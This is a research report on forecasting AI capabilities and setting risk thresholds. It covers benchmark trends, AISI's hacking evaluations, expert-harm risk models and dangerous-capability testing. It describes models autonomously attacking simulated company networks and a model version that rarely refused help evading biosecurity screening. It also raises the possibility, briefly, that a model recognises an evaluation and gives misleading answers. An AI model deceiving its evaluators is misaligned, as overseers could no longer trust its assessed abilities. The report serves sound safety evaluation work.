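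The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could not plausibly explain most of the rise.

Other measures changed little over part of the same period. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, two successive OpenAI flagships, the Epoch index rose from 162 to 166. OpenAI reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%.

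A benchmark's score follows an S-shaped curve as the index rises, so it can jump suddenly even when the underlying ability measured by the index improves at a constant rate. For example, if a benchmark has a steepness of 0.4 per index point, its score rises from 5% to 95% while the index rises by 15 points, which takes a year at the recent rate.

A forecaster could predict such a rise after a few models had scored well above zero, because their scores would show how difficult the benchmark is and how steeply scores on it rise. Before that, a forecaster can learn very little from a score of zero, because a model would get zero whether success were one year away or ten.

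A combined index can also hide a skill that really improves abruptly. If models gained the equivalent of 30 points on two of 37 benchmarks and nothing on the others, a simple average would rise by less than two points. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but it has the same weakness. A leading model's abilities can also be uneven. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

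### The trend in hacking ability

Hacking is the dangerous skill with the best public record of forecasts and outcomes. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. From these times and the models' success rates, it calculates each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert if the model is expected to succeed at it 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

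In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, tested after the second estimate, were both far above either trend.

The first revision shortened the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which raised the implied yearly increase from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. If AISI had believed that a horizon 16 times longer would be dangerous, the revision would have cut the expected time to reach it from 32 months to 19. The second trend then failed within about three months.

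AISI had checked the 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore did not depend on any single past model, but the check could not show whether future models would follow it.

How far the two models exceeded the trend is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task, fewer than they can use productively. With so few failures, there is little evidence of the task length at which their success rates would begin to fall. A later version of Mythos Preview also did better than the first one AISI received, so abilities can change noticeably without a developer announcing a new model. AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated break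 from the trend or the start of a faster one.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A regulator therefore can't rule out a jump in hacking ability just because a company plans to train its next model for something else.

### Whether Mythos was a jump

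Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Observers soon disagreed about whether the model was a break from earlier ones.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, thought the panic was misplaced. According to Clawdbytes (2026), he argued that Mythos was on trend on the Epoch index, that much of its improvement came from conventional software tools, and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. His last point is a reasonable objection to treating METR's headline figure as a measure of reliable work, but it doesn't explain AISI's result, which used an 80% success threshold and still showed a break from the trend.

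In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also called Mythos roughly on trend, but he meant the trend for models of its size and training compute. He gives neither figure, so readers cannot check the claim. If he is right, Mythos could still be well ahead of the trend by date, because a company that suddenly spends more on training can reach the same point on Ball's trend sooner. Ball's comparison is more relevant to someone making a prediction before training.

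Anthropic's results fell between these positions. The company fitted a straight line to its earlier models' scores on an internal version of the Epoch index, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released shortly afterwards, scored one point above it. The estimate for Mythos is fairly uncertain. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model well.

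| Measure | Compared with | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks, at 80% success | Earlier models by date | Far above both of AISI's trends |
| METR's software tasks, at 80% success | Earlier models by date | Including it shortens the doubling time from 4.2 to 4 months, by AISI's calculation |
| Anthropic's internal index | Anthropic's earlier models by date | About five months ahead |
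| Epoch index, as Marcus reads it | Earlier models by date | On trend |
| General ability, in Ball's judgement | Models of similar size and compute | On trend |

These results are compatible because a model can be exceptional at hacking without being exceptional overall. Only the hacking result is directly relevant to whether the model could damage a power station's software.

METR later found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, using unpublished data that included results from unreleased models. Infobae reports that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace, so the acceleration became clear only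 when the unreleased models were included.

METR cautioned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version. Still, if METR is right, someone who watched only released models could have missed a change of speed for months. Astra's place on the long-run line is consistent with this, because that line tracks the best released model from any company, while METR was studying one company's internal progress.

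### Forecasts by people

Expert judgement has not done better than the trend lines. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. It later scored four of their AI forecasts. Three were about benchmark scores by mid-2025, and the fourth was about whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. An AI system did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the real outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%.

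Four related questions are a small sample, but the errors were all in the same direction. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in a newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

People closer to the technology made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

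*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, can look too slow or too fast depending on which outcome is measured. In the scenario, AI soon takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's speed doubled several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Naam says that the tasks models complete inside OpenAI are falling further behind the scenario. Both could be right if models are improving quickly at work that computers can check and slowly at other work.

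In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions tried automating the judgement. Once a benchmark becomes too easy, all good models get the same score, but the records of how they solved the problems still differ. The researchers had a language model compare these records two at a time and judge which showed more ability. They based a scale for these judgements on models from one half-year, then used it to estimate how well models from the next half-year would do on harder problems.

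For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the typical error was about 0.5 units of ability. In the simplest version of this scale, one unit multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by about 2.7. Guessing that each new model would be as able as the average of the old ones gave a typical error of about 1.2 units, but that guess is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. The judges did best in programming and hacking. In mathematics and science, they did no better than the guess in four of the ten half-year tests.

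The method failed worst on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units, which would put the odds of solving a given problem too low by a factor of 8 to 20. The typical error for three ordinary models from the same months was still about 0.5 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judges removed only about half of the squared error. The method can replace a harder test that nobody has written yet, but it needs the new model's answers, so it can't predict the ability of a model that doesn't exist.

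### Jumps in older technologies

AI has too short a history to show how often large surprises occur, so the research group AI Impacts looked at other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record has been growing by two units a year and suddenly gains 200, the jump equals a hundred years of progress. The group subtracted the time since the previous record to get the size of the discontinuity. It counted a discontinuity of at least a hundred years as large, and called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

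Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. The group had deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general. Only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. One was the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012.

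Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest discontinuities described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020). Weight for weight, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists the need for a critical mass, a newly discovered source of energy and enormous spending as possible reasons.

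Other jumps came from steady progress that had been irrelevant until it crossed some threshold. Aeroplanes flew faster and farther each year, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did, in 1919, it was already about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump with intercontinental missiles by watching the speed of rockets, because a missile has to reach a certain speed to travel that far. The ability to carry out an attack that works only when every step works could appear in the same way. To predict it, a forecaster would have to know the threshold and track the right skill.

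Whether something counts as a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the sizes of large warships had been accelerating, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

Mythos came five months earlier than expected, far short of the ten years that count as a discontinuity in this study. But that standard suits slow technologies better than fast ones. AISI's second trend lasted less than five months, and a company or government that planned its safeguards around the expected date would not have them ready in time.

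### How far ahead prediction has worked

The least specific forecast held up best. A straight line through the Epoch index was accurate for almost ten months, though a line drawn before reasoning models appeared would have failed. METR's first doubling time correctly implied that models would soon handle much longer tasks, but the timing was off by a factor of two. Hacking is the only dangerous skill with a comparable record, and AISI's trends for it each lasted a few months.

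If the doubling time could be anywhere from four to eight months, a threshold three doublings away could be one to two years off. AISI says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well the same skills would work against real systems with active defences.

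## Risk models that turn a level of harm into a capability limit

A capability forecast can be used to predict when AI will become dangerous only if the dangerous level of capability is already known. To try to identify that level, risk modellers choose an amount of harm that society would tolerate, estimate how much harm AI would add at each level of capability, and look for the level at which the estimate reaches the tolerable amount.

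### Starting from a tolerable level of harm

Koessler and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a system's abilities to deaths or economic damage. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which risk would pass the risk threshold without added safeguards.

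Regulators disagree on the first step, which is choosing an acceptable level of harm. In many industries they accept a yearly risk of death of one in a million for an individual, but their limits for accidents that kill a thousand people differ widely. British limits for transporting dangerous substances accept a probability of one in a million per year for such an accident. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in 100 billion per year, 100,000 times as strict.

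They also have to choose a baseline. Koessler and her co-authors would usually count only the harm that AI adds, in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if the baseline includes the models that rivals are likely to release, each company can excuse a reckless release by arguing that its rivals will be reckless too.

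The procedure lets a regulator be equally strict about hacking and biological weapons, because it measures both in the same unit of harm. It also commits a company to a limit beforehand, which makes it harder for the company to decide, once a model is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. Koessler and her co-authors still want the estimates to inform capability thresholds and release decisions without determining them. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A company with good reason to distrust a worrying estimate could also leave its capability threshold unchanged.

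### The expected-harm model

Wilber Anterola, Matthew Ball and their co-authors tried to calculate a danger threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They wanted a common minimum for companies whose own thresholds are hard to compare. For hacking, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's refers to additional harm, and Anthropic's current policy has none.

For each type of attack, the model multiplies three numbers:

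expected yearly harm = N × P × h

For each type of attack, the modeller multiplies the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm when it does (h). The modeller does this for a world without AI and a world with it, subtracts the first result from the second, and adds up the differences over all types of attack.

Most serious attacks have several phases, and P is then the product of the chances of completing each phase, given success in the earlier ones. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of breaking into a network is 0.60 and the chance of then running malicious code is 0.50. The chances for the later phases, from gaining wider privileges to doing the final damage, are 0.70, 0.65, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, so the whole attack succeeds about 8.4% of the time. Attackers have better chances when they can choose between methods. If two independent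 ways in each work 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 64% of the time.

In the last step, the modeller multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model over the internet, lower if the developer restricts access, and higher if anyone can download the model.

### The result for hacking

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year. They divide this among ten types of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For example, they attribute $100 billion to ransomware attacks on large companies, based on 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and $4 million per success. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of these extra attempts would succeed,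 which adds $12 billion. Over all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public.

Only two of the inputs have much evidence behind them.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cybercrime damage without AI | $500 billion (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Surveys of British businesses and American individuals, and global security spending |
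| Success in a full attack on a simulated company network | 6 out of 10 for Mythos Preview | AISI's tests |
| Division of the damage among ten types of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Assumption, chosen to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Assumption |
| Success of the extra attempts, where AISI's result does not apply | 0.1% to 30% | Assumption |
| Effect of restricting or widening access | From almost 0 to 2 times public access | Assumption |

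Even the measured success rate comes from a simulation and may not hold against real companies. The 8.4% in the earlier example is an estimate of the same rate by a different method, and it is about seven times lower. The paper reports both figures and does not resolve the difference. If the lower figure is right, the harm that AI adds through attacks on large companies falls from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

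Other errors could instead make the estimate of harm too low. The calculation applies the 60% success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm from ransomware against large companies would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare their total with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. They find that the total for public access exceeds the benchmark even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of the estimate. This test varies only the annual cost of cybercrime, but the total is also proportional to the assumed rise in attempts, for which they cite no measurement.

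The comparison is also weak, as they acknowledge, because the legal figure is for a single incident and theirs is a yearly total. Phishing, scams, common malware and ransomware against small firms make up 73% of that total, while the most sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, contribute only about $0.25 billion. A high total could therefore reflect a lot of ordinary crime and little risk of catastrophe. Regulators in other industries often avoid this problem by setting separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

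The paper's proposed minimum is much simpler than its harm model. Under the proposal, a company should strengthen its safeguards once a model completes AISI's whole simulated attack at least some of the time, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Harder tasks would define further levels. Anterola and colleagues chose this point because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and they say the choice does not depend on the dollar figures.

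The dollar figures could not have produced the limit, because no test score brings the estimate down to the $1 billion benchmark. Even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, the estimate is $49.9 billion, about fifty times the benchmark, because the assumed contribution to phishing and other common crime does not change with the test score. So even for hacking, nobody has yet derived a capability limit from a tolerable level of harm.

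The proposed minimum also depends on how many times evaluators run the test. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which takes only one success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Success rates keep rising as models use more tokens, so a model that fails within the token limit might succeed beyond it.

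### Why biology got no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same structure to biological weapons, with six stages from planning and acquiring materials to delivery and avoiding detection. They do not estimate harm or give a limit that a company could apply today.

Risk models for sophisticated biological attacks are harder to check than those for cybercrime, mainly because such attacks have been so rare in modern times. Modellers of cybercrime can check their assumptions against breach reports and records of software flaws. With biological attacks, there are too few cases to observe how often people attempt them, how often each stage succeeds or how many people would die. Experts can estimate these numbers, but there are no records to check the estimates against.

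Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. Models already reach the top score on questions about planning, and on a test of practical virology they score about 52% and experts about 22%. But no existing test combines coverage of all the stages, room for models' scores to rise, and support from several independent groups.

Good scores on the early stages may also matter little. If the physical work succeeds only 1% of the time, perfect planning cannot raise the overall chance above 1%. Anterola and colleagues warn against being too reassured by this, because an attacker who has several ways to complete a stage is harder to stop, and laboratory automation and biological design tools may be weakening the practical barriers.

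The proposed limit would apply when simulations based on expert estimates showed AI raising the chance of a successful attack by a fixed factor, such as two, with the gains concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery. Nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates this would require.

### A limit on the speed of AI research

For AI that automates AI research, the paper sets a limit on the speed of progress instead of estimating harm, because nothing comparable has happened before. Under this limit, a model should trigger safeguards if it causes AI to progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

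The numbers come from the companies' policies. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, and OpenAI's to a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. A year at double speed produces one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the normal speed produce fifteen months of progress instead of three, which is also one extra year. The two policies therefore describe the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three.

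Anterola and colleagues tested Mythos Preview against this limit, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 134 days later. This is a rise of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4. Reaching the limit would have taken a rise of about 20 points in three months, so Mythos Preview did not reach it.

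A regulator could apply this limit now, but it isn't tied to a tolerable level of harm. It is a minimum that the companies had already more or less accepted. It can detect an acceleration only after it has happened, and a company could hide one by delaying a release. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is far below the limit. The limit also doesn't distinguish between a self-sustaining research loop and a company that has bought more chips.

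### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose each of the three numbers could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and that the errors are independent.

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the total of several independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. Three equal errors give a total √3 times as large as one of them, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, and ranges from $15 million to $670 million. If all three errors happen to be in the same direction, the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the range is $3.7 million to $2.7 billion.

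The same uncertainty affects the capability limit. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $100 million of harm. To convert that into a success rate in a test, it needs the number of attempts, the damage per success, and the relation between success in the test and success against real targets. If the best guess is that the two success rates are equal, the limit is a 10% success rate in the test. With a threefold uncertainty in each of the three inputs, the limit could be anywhere from 1.5% to 67%. If all three errors raised the calculated limit, it could exceed 100%, and even a model that passed the test every time would be within it.

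If models are improving quickly, they may cross even such a wide range in a short time. On AISI's simulated network, the best result rose from no complete attacks in ten attempts in February 2026 to six in ten in April. A regulator who acted at 1.5% instead of 67% would have acted only a few months early.

Real models have many more inputs, so modellers usually do the calculations by computer. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely each level of harm is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make this simulation a standard step. Anterola and colleagues have not yet run one, and their $67.9 billion figure comes from a single calculation using central values.

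### Asking experts

When nobody has measured an input, modellers ask experts to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, look at a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business.

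The choice of experts can matter as much as the way a modeller questions them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of catastrophic risk from specialists and superforecasters. The median superforecaster's estimate fell at about the 15th to 20th percentile of the specialists' estimates. The essay favours the superforecasters' estimates, partly because of their record on other questions, but notes that the evidence is scant. However, superforecasters have predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than specialists.

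Experts are also scarce and expensive, so Barrett and colleagues had language models stand in for experts in their other scenarios, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this is circular, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable model might also recognise the exercise and give misleading answers. Some studies have found that models' estimates correlate well with those of human experts, but this doesn't show that either set is correct.

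### What the models leave out

Jackson and her co-authors drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the problems they list would remain even if the experts agreed.

Most risk models treat their inputs as independent, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If a modeller underestimates one ability, their estimates of the others are likely to be too low as well. In the three-factor example, these correlated errors increase the uncertainty from 6.7-fold towards 27-fold. Estimating how each pair of inputs is related is laborious, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

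One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The diagram can also include defences. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 separate probabilities, and a standard network cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

Risk models also cover only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, so their totals may be best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government decide which defence to pay for first, but it cannot show that a system is safe. The designers of Castle Bravo similarly left the lithium-7 reaction out of their calculation.

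The inputs to these models are also hard to estimate. A benchmark can show that an ability exists, but not how often someone will use it to do harm. Incident reports rarely record whether AI played a part. As more criminals adopt AI, researchers will find it harder to tell how much damage those criminals would have done without it.

Checking the results is harder still. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but AI risk models describe catastrophes that have not happened and that the models are meant to help prevent. Jackson and her co-authors suggest checking each part separately. For example, researchers could give novices an AI model, measure how much better they do at one stage of an attack, and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that stage.

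### False precision

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Some workshop participants feared that detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy, because each added detail needs another number that nobody has measured. Companies also have a reason to favour low estimates. Koessler and her co-authors warn that a company could choose assumptions that lead to the answer it wants and give that answer an "added veneer of plausibility". They suggest asking different outside experts about different stages of an attack, so that no single expert controls the final result.

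One response is to map the steps from a dangerous capability to a catastrophe without assigning probabilities, as Chin (2025) does with flowcharts in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. The flowcharts can show where a safeguard might interrupt these steps, but they can't be used to decide whether a 20% success rate in a test is too high.

Koessler and her co-authors reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model. A policy that forbids "meaningful" help to terrorists contains an implicit guess about how many terrorists would use the help and how far they would get. If the company writes down its numbers, outsiders can see that guess and dispute it. Readers can see the conflict between 8.4% and 60% only because Anterola and colleagues published both figures.

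This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but it does not make them accurate enough to base a release decision on. They are more reliable for comparisons. Jackson and her co-authors note that two risk models can give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order.

### A threshold that moves

A critical mass also depends on the surroundings, as the two accidents with a plutonium core at Los Alamos showed. But physicists can calculate k, the neutron multiplication factor, for a given arrangement, and the surrounding material does not change in response to the result. An AI system's surroundings include criminals, companies and governments that change their behaviour as models improve.

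The effect of access is clearest in the estimates for Mythos Preview, though the exposure factors are all assumptions.

| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
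| Customers the developer has vetted | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Almost 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

To stay below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Vetting customers appears to achieve this, but harm would exceed the limit if the true exposure were a little over three times the assumed one. The factor for vetted access is a range because vetting works better against petty criminals, who will rarely pass an identity check, than against governments, which can pose as legitimate customers. If someone stole the model and published it, it would move from the last row of the table to the first, even though its capabilities would be the same.

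Better defences can raise the threshold. Anterola and colleagues leave out AI's benefits to defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. If better defences prevented half the added harm from phishing and other common crime, the total for public access would fall to $43.1 billion. A model too dangerous to release today might be acceptable once companies have repaired the flaws it can find.

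The threshold can also fall. The calculation assumes that AI adds a fixed percentage to the number of attacks, which makes sense while people carry them out. If a model could run attacks by itself, one criminal might launch as many attacks as a thousand criminals do now, and a previously tolerable success rate would be too high. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that modellers should revise their estimates after events such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates.

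## Tests of finished models, and the thresholds developers have declared crossed

Risk models cannot yet supply a capability limit, so AI companies choose their limits by judgement and then test each finished model to see whether it has reached one. Testers can now show fairly convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, and companies have increasingly had to make decisions without that assurance.

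### How a dangerous-capability test works

A tester starts with a feared outcome, such as criminals breaking into a company's network, and chooses tasks that stand in for it. The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. In an agentic test, the model gets a goal, a computer and a budget of tokens, and works by itself until it succeeds or the budget runs out. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

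Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should become standard practice, because a model that answers questions well may still not help anyone do harm. They recommend testing the model alone, people working with the model, and people using ordinary tools such as web search. Their main measure is the uplift ratio, which is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. If people can do a task with the model but not without it, the ratio is infinite, and they think such a model deserves the closest scrutiny.

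All of these tests rely on harmless substitute tasks that require similar skills, since researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show first that results on a substitute predict results on other, similar tasks. They suggest that the substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results, which could still leave most of it unexplained.

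Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block harmful questions and answers. If these safeguards are in place during a test, the tester can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, therefore tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, including one with no biological safeguards.

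According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which then supplied a version that refused every such request. The model's knowledge of biology presumably stayed the same, but the danger fell because it depends on safeguards as well as ability.

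### Ruling an ability in, and ruling it out

If a model breaks into a test network by itself even once, that proves it can break into networks of that kind, provided that the model didn't cheat and the network worked as the testers intended.

A model can fail a test for many reasons besides inability. The prompt may have been poor, the budget too small or the software around the model badly designed. Testers try to remove these obstacles through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do, but they can never be sure they have tried everything. To rule out an ability, they need good reason to think the model would also fail for anyone else who might plausibly use it, including people with more time and better tools.

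Testers often have little time with a model, while attackers can keep experimenting for as long as it is available. SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, on 13 November.

Chance also affects test results. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If it fails all 300 attempts, the upper end falls to 1%. But repetition reduces only the error due to chance, and 300 failures with a poor prompt are little evidence of how the model would do with a good one.

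Researchers usually design experiments to avoid claiming an effect that does not exist. Vaccaro and colleagues think safety tests should put more weight on avoiding missed effects, because overlooking a dangerous ability is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift.

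They also object to calling a model safe because a study found "no significant difference", since a very small study will almost never find a significant difference. Researchers should instead do an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable and claim safety only if the whole range of plausible results stays below that level.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

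The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Some of the 153 participants could use only the internet, and the others could also use the AI models of the time. They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

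With groups of equal size, those percentages correspond to about four people and five. The uplift ratio is 0.8, but a rough calculation from such small numbers puts the true ratio anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.8. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift but almost no evidence against a twofold one, which Anterola and his co-authors suggested as a possible limit for biology. Researchers would need more than 1,000 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

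The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. Participants with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people anywhere from about a quarter less successful to more than twice as successful.

Models' high scores on written virology questions therefore don't guarantee useful help at a laboratory bench. But the trial used mid-2025 models and beginners, so it can't rule out uplift from a model released a year later, or for someone with a biology degree.

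### Simulated company networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because a tester can build a whole computer network and let a model attack it. One such network, which AISI calls The Last Ones, simulates a small company with weak defences. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and every attempt starts from the same entry point.

Counting completed steps shows progress even before a model can complete the whole attack. AISI's researchers gave a series of models 10 million tokens per attempt and found that the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. The best attempt reached step 22, and no model completed the attack until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

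AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for ordinary business, administration and research. The builders added strong defences and didn't plant any route for an attacker to find. The models' only instruction was to gain control of the Windows computers on the research side. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

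AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which implies a true success rate of at least about 78%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the model's median time as 15.4 hours and median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

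Even these successes prove an ability only under particular conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. An important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they started closer to their goal than AISI intended. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.

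An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, and Help Net Security notes that larger budgets, better software or a human guide could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

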